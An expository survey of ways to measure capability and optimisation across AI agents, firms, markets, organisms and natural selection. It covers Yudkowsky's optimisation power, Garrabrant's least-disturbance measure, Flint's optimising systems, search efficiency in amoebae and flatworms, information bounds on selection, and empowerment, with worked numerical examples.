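The density of a system S is log₂ N(S) ÷ C(S), where N(S) is the number of independent outputs S can produce and C(S) is the length of a full description of S in bits. Two outputs are independent if neither helps to predict the other. A rock has a density of about 0, because its responses are nearly all predictable from one another. A single logic gate has two independent outputs and takes about 4 bits to describe, so its density is log₂ 2 ÷ 4 = 0.25. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 ÷ 700, or about 0.01.

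Choi puts more emphasis on how density changes as the problems get bigger. The density of a multiplication table falls as the table grows, while that of an adding circuit stays the same, because a circuit for numbers twice as long needs about twice as many parts. A program for long multiplication stays the same length however long the numbers are, so its density grows without limit. Choi says that such a system "knows" multiplication.

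Density separates understanding a rule from memorising its results, but it does not rank systems by what they achieve. A logic gate has 25 times the density of the small multiplication table, although the table is more useful to a shopkeeper. Density also depends on the subject area and on the level of detail in the description. A description of a firm that included everything its employees know would be far longer than one that listed its procedures.

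#### Adaptive reach

Djordjevic keeps capability and efficiency apart. His measure of capability, *adaptive reach*, is:

A = the average of S(e) over a chosen distribution of environments e

S(e) is the probability that, in environment e, the system achieves its goal or stays within the conditions it needs to survive. The measure doesn't require a reward signal, so it can cover organisms and collective systems as well as AI agents. The criterion might be survival for a bacterium and solvency for a firm.

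Djordjevic tests it on three simple learners. The correct action depends on one bit of information, and each learner also sees a second, irrelevant bit. One learns the rule, another memorises the right action for every combination of the two bits, and the third memorises only the irrelevant bit. In training, the first two are always right and the third is right half the time. He then tries them in 1,000 environments with between one and four irrelevant bits, counting a success when a learner is right at least 80% of the time. The rule learner has a reach of 1.00 and the memoriser of combinations 0.54, although their training scores were the same. The learner that memorised the irrelevant bit has a reach of 0, partly because a learner that is right half the time never meets the 80% threshold.

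Reach applies to more kinds of system than universal intelligence does, but its numbers are harder to compare. Suppose a firm stays solvent in 80% of the economic conditions on one list, and a strain of bacteria survives at 80% of the temperatures on another. Both have a reach of 0.8, but their environments and standards of success have nothing in common. A rock would also have a high reach if success meant only remaining intact. Djordjevic excludes such cases with a separate quantity, the amount of information in a system's internal state that helps it predict or control what matters to its success. He also measures how much of this information a system gains for the energy it uses. He presents the three results as a profile and says they do not give a complete ranking on one scale.

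#### Generality

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence and instead measure *generality*, a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks. The paper compares language models' scores on ARC with their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and with their results on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. Models with higher ARC scores often did not do better on the other measures. Measuring generality requires neither a fixed list of tasks nor a hidden trait called intelligence that explains success on all of them.

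They also argue that an average is not enough, because two models can have the same average even though one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails easy ones. They therefore plot each model's success rate against task difficulty and calculate how widely its successes spread along that scale. Their second measure of generality is 1 divided by this spread.

This second number can mislead unless it is read alongside a measure of how much the model can do. Under the formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder scores about 1.22, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.11. The weaker model scores higher because its successes are closer together in difficulty. Difficulty is also hard to define across different kinds of system. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a computer, so a single ordering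 of tasks from easy to hard may not suit both.

### Tasks as voters

In *social choice theory*, economists have long studied the similar problem of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, apply the theory to concepts that depend on several dimensions, such as how democratic a country is, by treating each dimension as a voter. The same approach can treat each task as a voter on which system is more capable.

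Under the simplest voting rule, one system ranks above another if it does better on most tasks. In the example at the start of this section, the agent does better than the firm on Tasks 1 and 3, the firm does better than the market on Tasks 1 and 2, and the market does better than the agent on Tasks 2 and 3. The rankings form a cycle, so there is no most capable system under this rule.

Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options using only the voters' rankings of those two. If the number of voters is finite, one of them must be a dictator whose preferences always prevail. If the voters are tasks, the overall ranking would be the ranking on one task.

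*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) shows why a single environment would be a poor test of capability. For any agent, there is another that ignores its observations and makes the same moves the first agent would make in that environment. Both get the same reward, so the test can't distinguish a skilled agent from one that replays a fixed sequence of moves.

Arrow's result does not apply to infinitely many voters, and the voters here are environments, of which there are infinitely many. Alexander uses this to build a consistent ranking without a dictator. An *ultrafilter* specifies which sets of environments count as winning coalitions. Exactly one of any set and its complement wins, and the overlap of two winning sets also wins. If A beats B on one winning set and B beats C on another, then A beats C on their overlap, so the ranking cannot cycle.

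Nobody can use this ranking in practice, because mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist but can't write one down. The ranking also ignores the size of a victory, so a lead of 10,000 points counts no more than a lead of 0.00001. Another of Alexander's theorems shows that if a team assigns each environment to one of two specialists, it ranks exactly level with one of them, however well it chooses. The team therefore can't outrank both specialists. This is a particular problem for ranking firms, because this form of division of labour is one of the main reasons to have a firm.

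#### Different kinds of scale

Weighted averages avoid the cycle because they use the sizes of differences, so they work only if those sizes are meaningful. A preference ordering and a judge's ranking of ten designs are both *ordinal* scales, which don't give the sizes of differences. Utility is an *interval* scale, on which differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary. Weight is a *ratio* scale, so it makes sense to say one object is twice as heavy as another.

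Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about concepts whose dimensions fall into separate groups, each with its own kind of scale and with no way to compare one group with another. A firm's capability might depend on its output in tonnes and on a judge's ranking of its designs. One would like an overall ranking to have these properties:

- It covers every possible combination of scores, and depends on nothing else.
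- A system that scores higher on every dimension ranks higher overall.
- Tiny changes in the scores do not overturn a clear result.
- Re-expressing the scores on an equally valid scale changes nothing.
- No group of dimensions settles every comparison alone.

Khmelnitskaya proved that no rule meets all of these conditions. A rule that meets the other conditions must ignore every group of dimensions except one.

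Hedden and Nebel think the mistake lies in the condition about re-expressing scores. If all of an object's measurements double, the object may be twice as big, or someone may have switched from inches to half-inches. The standard mathematics uses only the numbers, so it doesn't distinguish these cases. Hedden and Nebel replace the numbers with quantities, such as 5 kilograms instead of 5. A rule can then give one tonne of output the same weight as two hours of saved time. Converting tonnes to kilograms doesn't change the ranking, but doubling the output can.

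This makes an overall number possible without a dictator, but it permits a huge variety of rules. Hedden and Nebel recommend none of them and suspect that no single method suits every concept. For capability, someone still has to decide how many hours a tonne is worth, and a hospital and a steelworks could reasonably give different answers.

### Comparisons that hold under any weighting

Some comparisons don't need that decision. Suppose a new version of the AI agent scores 9, 5 and 6, and the old version scored 9, 4 and 5. The new version is at least as good on every task and better on two, so no choice of weights can put the old version ahead. This holds even if the marks are only ordinal, because it only requires comparing marks within each task.

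Other conclusions hold under every weighting but depend on what the marks mean. A fourth system that scores 5 on every task can never come first in a weighted average, even though none of the other three beats it on every task. For any weights, the averages of the agent, the firm and the market add up to 18, so at least one of them is 6 or more, while the fourth system's average is always 5. But suppose the marks show only the order of the systems on each task, and a fairer scale would replace each 4 with 0 and each 5 with 8, and keep each 9. The order on each task stays the same, but the fourth system now totals 24 and the others 17 each.

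Partial agreement about the weights can also settle a comparison. Suppose a second firm scores 9, 9 and 4. It scores five marks more than the original agent on Task 2 and one mark less on Task 3, so it falls behind only if Task 3 has more than five times the weight of Task 2. If everyone agrees that each task deserves at least 20% of the weight, no task can have more than 60%. Task 3 can then have at most three times the weight of Task 2, so the second firm is ahead on every weighting they would accept.

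It is hard for one system to be at least as good as another at every task, and it gets harder as tasks are added. If a coin toss decided each task, the chance that one of two systems would win them all would be 1 in 4 with three tasks and 1 in 512 with ten. In practice, a system that is good at one task is often good at similar ones, so one system wins every task more often than that, particularly when the two are versions of the same AI agent. This should happen less often between systems that produce different things, such as a market that sets prices and a firm that builds hospitals.

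Leike and Hutter proved that if the list of tasks includes every computable environment, no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. If two agents ever act differently, some environment leads both to that point, then rewards one forever and gives the other nothing. The improved AI agent would lose to its old version in an environment that rewards only the old version's mistakes. Excluding that environment, which nobody would ordinarily count as a task, is already a judgement about what matters.

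The original agent, firm and market have no ranking of this kind, because each is best at one task and worst at another. An investor who cares mostly about Task 1 should choose the agent, and one who cares mostly about Task 3 should choose the market. The two investors can agree on every mark in the table and still disagree about which system is more capable in general.

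## Can optimisation be measured without assuming an agent?

Another approach is to look only at results and estimate how unlikely such a good outcome would have been by chance. Randomly arranged bricks rarely form a house, and random DNA rarely codes for a working eye, whether or not anyone intended the result. If we can express this improbability as a number, we could in principle compare a builder with natural selection without first deciding which of them is an agent.

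### Optimisation power in bits

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a number in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a preference ordering of the outcomes and a *baseline*, which gives the probability of each outcome without the process. The optimisation power of an outcome x is:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, under the baseline)

The second best of eight equally likely outcomes again scores 2 bits, and a one-in-a-million result scores about 20. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because many results are far less likely than that. For example, producing a play as good as Shakespeare's by randomly reordering a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries.

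Yudkowsky was thinking of a mind's preferences, but the formula works with any ordering, such as the number of surviving offspring or the tonnes of steel produced. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) gives the example of a container with a different gas in each half. If more disordered states count as better, the gases move up the ordering as they mix, although no part of the container is optimising. The mixed gases would still score only one or two bits if the baseline makes every arrangement of the molecules equally likely, because almost all arrangements are well mixed.

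The score is meaningless if an observer chooses the ordering after seeing the outcome. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, so someone who claims that the coin "wanted" exactly that sequence could credit it with 30 bits. *Defining optimization* discusses this problem of trivial targets, in which one can describe any history as aiming at exactly what happened. Yudkowsky's answer is that an observer should infer the goal from some of the evidence and accept it only if it improves predictions of the rest enough to justify the added complexity. The coin's goal fails this test because stating it takes as long as listing the flips.

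A high score doesn't prove that an optimiser was at work. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines a situation in which any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

### What the bits leave out

Random choice scores above zero on average, because the score is never negative. Someone who picks one of the eight outcomes at random scores 1.09 bits on average, so 2 bits is less impressive than it looks. Someone who makes 1,000 random attempts and keeps the best will typically score 10 or 11 bits without any skill.

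In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), another commenter objected that the formula doesn't include the number of trials, so exhaustive search, which tries every option, would get the highest possible score. The reply was that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline. If someone is going to destroy a machine in a year unless it has produced something, and its exhaustive search takes longer than that, the machine will score zero. This answers the objection for a complete system, but it means that we can't assign an optimisation power to a search method on its own.

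The score is also a poor measure of how difficult a problem is. Suppose one program has to find the number that gives 700,000 when added to 300,000, and another has to find the only combination of 20 true-or-false values that satisfies a complicated logical formula. If each has about a million candidates, both score about 20 bits for the right answer, though the first problem needs only subtraction. Yudkowsky accepts that his measure does not describe effort. He argues that difficulty depends on the searcher, since a problem that one mind cannot solve may be trivial for another.

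Larger sets of outcomes allow higher scores. If we add eight worse outcomes to the original eight and make all 16 equally likely, the same result scores 3 bits instead of 2. A process that always finds the best of eight options cannot score more than 3 bits, while one that gets into the top 1% of a huge set scores 6.6 bits.

More bits may also bring little benefit. Suppose solutions have values from 0 to 1, and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01.

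A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits of optimisation. The score therefore depends heavily on a process's situation, which is also why the economist Robin Hanson asked how optimisation power differs from wealth.

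### Scoring plans with uncertain results

Most actions can lead to several outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the obvious way of scoring a plan, which is to average the bits of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and the baseline gives each a probability of 1/3. Plan A always produces the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. Plan B produces the worst or the best outcome with equal probability, so its expected utility is 2. The middle outcome scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits, the best scores −log₂(1/3), or 1.58 bits, and the worst scores 0. Plan B therefore averages 0.79 bits, more than Plan A's 0.58, even though its expected utility is lower than Plan A's and also below the baseline's 2.33.

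They then listed six conditions that a better measure should meet:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing.
- A plan with the same expected utility as the baseline scores zero.
- A plan with a higher expected utility scores higher.
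- If someone chooses between two plans at random, the score is the average of the plans' scores, weighted by the chance of choosing each.

Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth conditions. It fails the first because a tie changes the score abruptly. If the middle outcome's utility rises from 3.99 to 4, it ties with the best outcome, whose score falls from 1.58 bits to 0.58.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that a measure meets all six conditions only if it is expected utility on a different scale. The sixth condition means that each outcome has a score and a plan's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. The fifth requires these averages to rank plans exactly as expected utility does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then implies that the outcome scores are the original utilities with a new zero and unit, and the fourth condition sets the zero at the baseline's expected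 utility.

One simple measure of this kind takes the gap between two chosen outcomes as its unit:

score = (plan's expected utility − baseline's expected utility) ÷ (utility of one chosen outcome − utility of another)

With the best and worst outcomes as the reference points, Plan A scores 0.17 and Plan B scores −0.08. These scores are sensible, but they provide almost no information beyond expected utility. The measure therefore fails a seventh, informal condition, that it should be interesting and not behave strangely.

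This is not a strict impossibility result, because the unit could depend on the baseline and the utilities in some complicated way. Nobody has shown that every such choice would be uninteresting, and the proof could not have covered this because "interesting" isn't a mathematical property.

One can also reject some of the conditions. If optimisation power is meant to measure how difficult a result is to achieve, a plan with lower expected utility should sometimes score higher. For example, robbing someone and getting away with it may be harder than earning a larger sum in an ordinary job.

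*Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already tried a version that uses utilities more directly. It measures every utility from the worst outcome, then takes the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and converts it to bits. In the example, the best outcome contributes 4/7 of the total, which gives 0.81 bits. But adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the score to 1.58 bits, even though the possible outcomes and their probabilities stay the same.

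#### The least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who studies the theory of agency, suggested giving up the sixth condition. His measure starts with *disturbance*, the amount by which an action changes the probabilities of outcomes, regardless of whether the change is good. One way to calculate it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions p and q:

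D(p‖q) = the sum of p(x) × log₂(p(x) ÷ q(x)) over all outcomes x

A plan's score is the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would do at least as well:

score = the minimum of D(baseline‖q), over every distribution q whose expected utility is at least the plan's

Plan A has an expected utility of 3. The smallest change that reaches this level shifts the probabilities of the worst, middle and best outcomes from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, a disturbance of 0.14 bits. Plan A changes the probabilities far more than that, but the extra change does not add to its score. A plan that is worse than the baseline has a negative score, whose size is the smallest disturbance that would raise expected utility to the baseline's level. For Plan B, this disturbance is 0.02 bits.

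| | Expected utility | Average bits (Yudkowsky) | Rescaled utility | Least disturbance, in bits (Garrabrant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Plan B | 2 | 0.79 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Garrabrant's measure meets the first five conditions, but one can no longer calculate a plan's score from scores for individual outcomes. Strangely, it also gives an infinite score to a plan that guarantees the best outcome, even if the baseline probability of that outcome was 99%. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence would make the score −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.01 bits, as in Yudkowsky's formula. "Least disturbance" is therefore incomplete until someone chooses how to measure disturbance.

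### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint takes a different approach in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defines an *optimising system* by three features:

- a set of *target configurations* towards which the system tends to move
- a larger *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which it does so
- robustness, meaning that it continues towards the same targets after a disturbance.

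One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. If someone changes the guess to 1.8 while the program is running, it still ends at about 1.414. In most software, overwriting a variable like this would cause a crash or a wrong answer. But the basin is smaller than Flint suggests, because his program minimises (x² − 2)², which has a second minimum at −1.414, and many negative guesses lead there instead.

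A team of builders with materials and a blueprint is also an optimising system, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back. A set of billiard balls is not, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't either, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

Flint does not require a separate part that does the optimising. A robot that moves a vase has one, but a tree does not. After losing a branch, the tree keeps growing towards its full size, and it may sprout again even if someone cuts it down at the base. Its DNA can't do this without the rest of the cell, and the cell needs the water and energy that the whole tree gathers.

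He proposes describing optimising systems by the size and variety of disturbances they can withstand, how clearly they divide into an optimiser and an object, and whether a tiny change could give them a new target. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak case because a barrier would stop it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system more robust to obstacles but more vulnerable to internal faults, because an error in one memory cell could disable the robot or reverse its goal.

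#### The bottle cap

Daniel Filan gives a counterexample to definitions that count a thing as an optimiser if an outcome would be much less likely without it. A bottle cap would count as an optimiser of the position of the water in a bottle, because the water would be much more likely to escape without the cap. Flint's definition excludes this case. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and nothing brings back a molecule that gets out.

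Yudkowsky can exclude the bottle cap in another way. He says we don't need to attribute a wish to a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" is a simpler description, and a bottle cap is likewise just a rigid object. Filan's second example is harder to dismiss this way, because a person's liver is complicated. Their bank balance would suffer without it, but it would be absurd to say that the liver is optimising the balance. For Flint, the optimising system is the person together with the economy. He thinks asking which part does the optimising is as pointless as asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

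This matters for firms and markets because we often can't identify one part that produces the result. Suppose a large order that reflects no new information pushes the price in a prediction market from 63 cents to 75, and other traders bring it back to 63. The market has recovered from a disturbance, even if nobody was trying to keep the price accurate.

Flint does not combine these features into a single score. An obvious candidate is −log₂(size of the target set ÷ size of the basin), which gives the bottle cap 0 bits. But this requires a way to count configurations and a decision about where the basin ends. A seed that becomes a tree scores far higher if the basin contains every arrangement of the atoms in the area than if it contains only those with a living seed or tree. Flint chooses the smaller basin, because a cloud of the same atoms would not turn into a tree.

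### Search efficiency in amoebae and flatworms

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a measure that includes effort. They describe a problem by the possible states of a system, the moves between them, the constraints on those moves, a way to evaluate states, and how far ahead the system can look. Each move has a cost, such as time or energy. Search efficiency is:

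K = log₁₀(expected cost of a random walk to the goal ÷ expected cost for the organism)

K is 0 if the organism does no better than chance. Each additional point, equal to 3.32 bits, means the organism is ten times as efficient.

A simple case shows how K relates to Yudkowsky's measure. Suppose a blind search makes independent tries, each with a probability q of success. It needs 1/q tries on average. If a process needs n tries of the same cost, its advantage in bits is:

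log₂(1 ÷ (q × n)) = −log₂ q − log₂ n

The first term is Yudkowsky's score, and the second subtracts the effort. Someone who takes 1,000 random tries to find a one-in-a-thousand solution gets 10 bits from Yudkowsky's formula but 0 from this one.

#### The amoeba

Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the formula to *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal towards food. In their model the food is 100 micrometres away, about ten cell lengths. They estimate that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to reach it, based on measurements of how amoebae wander without a signal. They put the amoeba's actual time at 100 seconds, which makes it 150 to 200 times as efficient as a random walk and gives a K of 2.18 to 2.30.

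Another standard formula for the random walk halves its expected time and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00. K is stable under such changes, because doubling or halving an estimate shifts it by only 0.3.

#### The flatworm

The second example is *Dugesia japonica*, a flatworm that can regrow its head. When researchers put these worms in a solution of barium chloride, most lost their heads within three days. By day 37, still in the solution, they had grown new heads that could tolerate it. The activity of about 2,700 of 138,026 genetic sequences had changed.

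Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm needed the right combination of just ten changes among these 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new one every 30 hours, going through them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21, or 70 bits.

They call this estimate conservative, but it depends heavily on details nobody has measured. The table uses their other figures and changes only the random searcher's task.

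| What the searcher has to do | K |
|---|---|
| Find the right 10 of all 138,026 sequences | about 38 |
| Find the right 10 of the 2,700 that changed | about 21 |
| Find the right 5 of the 2,700 that changed | about 8.6 |
| Test the 2,700 one at a time, if each useful change helps by itself | about −1.5 |

The last searcher is not a random walk over combinations, so it falls outside their definition. It could finish in one 30-hour cycle, because there are more cells than sequences to test. If the problem had this structure, the worm could succeed without a remarkable search. The figure of 21 also assumes that only one combination works. If a million do, K falls by 6.

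Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as its random comparison, and that the organism and the random walk must face exactly the same problem. They see it as an advantage that researchers have to state their assumptions to use the formula. That is a good reason to publish the assumptions with K, but stating them does not establish which row of the table is right.

K also doesn't show when the search took place. The worm may have inherited a general response to chemical stress, in which case part of the search happened through natural selection, long before the experiment. Yudkowsky raises a similar issue with Deep Blue. Its programmers might count their work as one achievement covering every later game, but the program has to search for good moves in each game.

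### Natural selection

Natural selection has no preferences, but we can rank genetic variants by how many offspring their carriers leave. Biologists also have a well-developed baseline, *neutral evolution*, in which mutation and chance change a population but no variant helps or harms reproduction.

#### A speed limit of one bit

Yudkowsky made an early attempt to calculate the limits of natural selection in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), drawing on older work in genetics. If two parents have 16 children and the population stays the same size, on average only two of the children reproduce. Selecting 2 children from 16 cuts the number by a factor of 8, which is 3 bits. He put the limit for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, shared by the whole gene pool.

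He then estimated how much genetic information selection can protect from copying errors. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million per generation, and he assumed that removing each harmful error requires one death. Under that assumption, selection could maintain at most 100 million meaningful bases, while the human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemical letters and so holds 2 bits, which means 100 million bases hold 25 megabytes.

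Yudkowsky's own simulation did not confirm this result. Wei Dai, who rewrote the program, found that the amount of information that selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the error rate, so halving the rate would quadruple the information. Yudkowsky added a warning to the article and advised readers not to cite the calculation.

#### A bound that grows with the population

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general limit. They measure information by the divergence between evolution with selection and neutral evolution:

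D = the sum of ψ(u) × log₂(ψ(u) ÷ φ(u)) over all possible results u

Here ψ(u) is the probability of result u with selection, and φ(u) is its probability without selection. Suppose a new variant appears in one member of an asexual population of 1,024. Without selection, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. If selection makes this certain, selection has accumulated 10 bits, the same as in Yudkowsky's formula. If selection raises the chance only to 2%, it has accumulated about 0.06 bits.

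This measure doesn't need a preference ordering. It counts every change selection makes to the probabilities, whereas Garrabrant's counts only the change needed to reach a given expected utility. It is also related to how repeatable evolution is. If two populations evolve separately in identical conditions, they will probably end up with the same DNA at sites under strong selection and different DNA elsewhere. Flint's robustness is similar, since it also concerns whether a system would reach the same outcome again.

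Hledík and colleagues proved that:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 where selection affects the choice of both parents. C is the average *cost of selection*, which measures how much selection changes each individual's chance of becoming a parent. If only the fitter half of a population can reproduce, C is 1 bit. In an asexual population of 10,000, the limit is then 10,000 bits per generation. Under Yudkowsky's argument, it would be 1 bit, because he applied the limit to the gene pool as a whole.

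Populations may gain far less than the limit, particularly under strong selection. In the population of 1,024, suppose only the carrier of the new variant reproduces. The variant takes over in one generation, and the population gains 10 bits at a cost of 10 bits. The limit was 10,240 bits, but most of the selection only made the variant spread faster, without changing where the population ended up. Weak selection wastes much less and can gain up to N bits for each unit of cost. Earlier researchers found stricter limits because their models left out chance, and so missed this advantage of weak selection.

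Weak selection is also better at maintaining information. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals, each with 1,000 genome sites that could hold either a beneficial or a harmful variant. Selection maintained only about 0.09 bits per site, but 88 bits in total, and this took 0.0012 bits per generation. For weak selection in large populations with frequent mutation, their formula gives the same inverse-square relationship that Wei Dai found. They have not found a general limit on how much information selection can maintain.

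The figures for gains per generation are also hard to compare with those for the amoeba and the flatworm, because D leaves out effort. Suppose a population of a million takes 1,000 generations to evolve one particular sequence of 20 DNA bases. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences, so selection has accumulated 40 bits. A blind search that tried a million random sequences per generation would need about 1.1 million generations, about 1,000 times as many, which gives a K of about 3, or 10 bits. The 30-bit difference is the effort of using a billion (about 2³⁰) individuals to find the sequence.

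### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is supposed to describe what would have happened without the process, but it is often unclear what to remove. Suppose a friend drives a passenger to the airport. If the passenger knows that the friend is a competent driver, arriving is no surprise, so it would count as almost no bits of optimisation. To measure the friend's contribution, the passenger has to ignore the friend's competence and keep everything else, perhaps by imagining a random turn at every junction. This already requires knowing which part is the optimiser. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem.

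People's own abilities also affect what they consider likely. Yudkowsky suggests that a solution we can find without effort seems probable to us, so we give little credit for it, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He thinks people said AI had made no progress partly because they compared programs with what was obvious to a human rather than with random noise.

One alternative, which *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests, is to compare every system with a fixed reference agent, which could be one that does nothing. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) uses a physical version of this idea. It divides the goal-directed work a system causes by the amount of information the system irreversibly processes. The work is measured against a baseline in which a passive object replaces the system in the same surroundings, so the system gets no credit for an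 avalanche that would have happened anyway.

Doing nothing is a natural baseline for a robot in an empty room, but less so for a firm with competitors. Suppose a construction company builds a hospital. The hospital represents an enormous number of bits of optimisation compared with a random arrangement of its materials. But if there was a 90% chance that another company would have built an equally good one, it represents only 0.15 bits compared with what would have happened without this company. The first number measures how unusual a hospital is as an arrangement of matter, and the second measures how much difference this company made.

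A market's score depends on the baseline used. Suppose a market predicts that a candidate will get 52% of the vote, and the candidate gets 54%. A random guess between 0 and 100 would come that close about 4% of the time, so the market scores 4.6 bits against this baseline. If the polls come that close half the time, the market scores 1 bit against them. The second baseline is more useful to someone who can read the polls for free.

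When two processes attempt the same task, the choice matters less. In Yudkowsky's measure, a better outcome never scores fewer bits than a worse one, whatever the baseline, although the size of the gap can change. With K, the baseline disappears from the comparison:

K₁ − K₂ = log₁₀(cost of process 2 ÷ cost of process 1)

If one amoeba reaches the food in 100 seconds and another takes 200, their K scores differ by 0.3, regardless of how long a random walk would take.

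This doesn't extend to averages over uncertain outcomes. When the baseline made the three outcomes equally likely, Plan A scored 0.58 bits and Plan B 0.79. If the baseline instead gives the worst outcome a probability of 80% and the others 10% each, Plan A scores 2.32 bits and Plan B 1.66, so the ranking reverses even though the plans and utilities are the same.

The baseline also doesn't cancel when the tasks differ. The flatworm's K of 21 and the amoeba's of about 2 come from two random searches, one through combinations of genes and the other across 100 micrometres. Most of the gap comes from the number of gene combinations in the flatworm model. If the flatworm had needed only one change out of the 2,700, the same calculation would put its score below the amoeba's.

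## Is capability the same as power?

A billionaire with no building skills can get a better house built than most carpenters could build for themselves. If we judge only by the result, the billionaire is the stronger optimiser. This problem underlies a 2008 comment under *Measuring Optimization Power*, in which Robin Hanson asked how intelligence differs from wealth and power. Another commenter answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since one can buy a phone that clever engineers designed. That answer explains how the billionaire gets the house, but it also credits the billionaire with the builders' abilities.

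### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with raw bits of optimisation. He gave a fuller answer the next day in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, which divides optimisation power by the resources used and requires success in many domains. His earlier post *Optimization* uses the same ratio to explain why he calls evolution stupid by human standards. Although no engineer can build a butterfly, engineers use far less time and material than millions of evolving species do.

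Hanson thought dividing by resources made little sense. He suggested using what economists call a *production function*, which gives a system's output on a task for each combination of inputs. One can then calculate how much the output rises when a particular input increases.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that dividing optimisation by resources was a naive method. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion calculations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve the same number of bits per calculation, but the second mind is probably much better designed. A random search would need about a trillion times as many tries to find the 80-bit result as the 40-bit one, while the second mind needed only twice as many calculations as the first. Yudkowsky still wanted to account for resources, because otherwise natural selection,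 which had 3.85 billion years to work with, could look as intelligent as engineers who had far less time. He accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

To compare the capability of two systems with equal resources, we need a way to tell when their resources are equal. Market prices can convert steel, labour and computing into dollars, which works for comparing two firms. But Yudkowsky pointed out that we can't use them to measure how smart a whole economy is, because the economy itself sets the prices. An economy that foolishly priced fuel at almost nothing would look efficient at those prices even while it wasted fuel.

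A production function shows how capability and power differ. The table gives invented figures for how many houses two firms could build in a year.

| Budget | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4 | 2 |
| $10 million | 30 | 40 |

Firm A is more capable with a small budget and Firm B with a large one. Suppose Firm A has $10 million and Firm B has $1 million. Firm A then has more power to build houses, because it can build 30 and Firm B can build only 2. Firm B would build 40 if it had Firm A's money. A capability claim can be about any resources R, including ones the system has never had, but a claim about power has to use the resources and conditions the system has now.

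### Empowerment

Some researchers measure power directly, by the options a system has. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain a measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S), over all ways of choosing the action A

S is what the agent observes afterwards, and I(A; S) is the *mutual information* between A and S, the average number of bits that knowing the action provides about the observation. Empowerment is therefore the most information that an agent's actions can carry to its later observations. If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

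Salge and colleagues use the example of an agent in a grid maze that can move north, east, south or west, or stay still. In an open area it can reach five different squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, walls block two moves and leave three reachable squares, so its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. With two steps, the agent in the open area has 25 sequences of moves, but many end on the same square, so it can reach only 13 squares and its empowerment is 3.7 bits.

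Unreliable actions carry less information. A light switch that always works gives a person 1 bit of empowerment. If the light does the opposite of what the person chose 10% of the time, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If it does so half the time, the person has no influence over the light and empowerment is 0.

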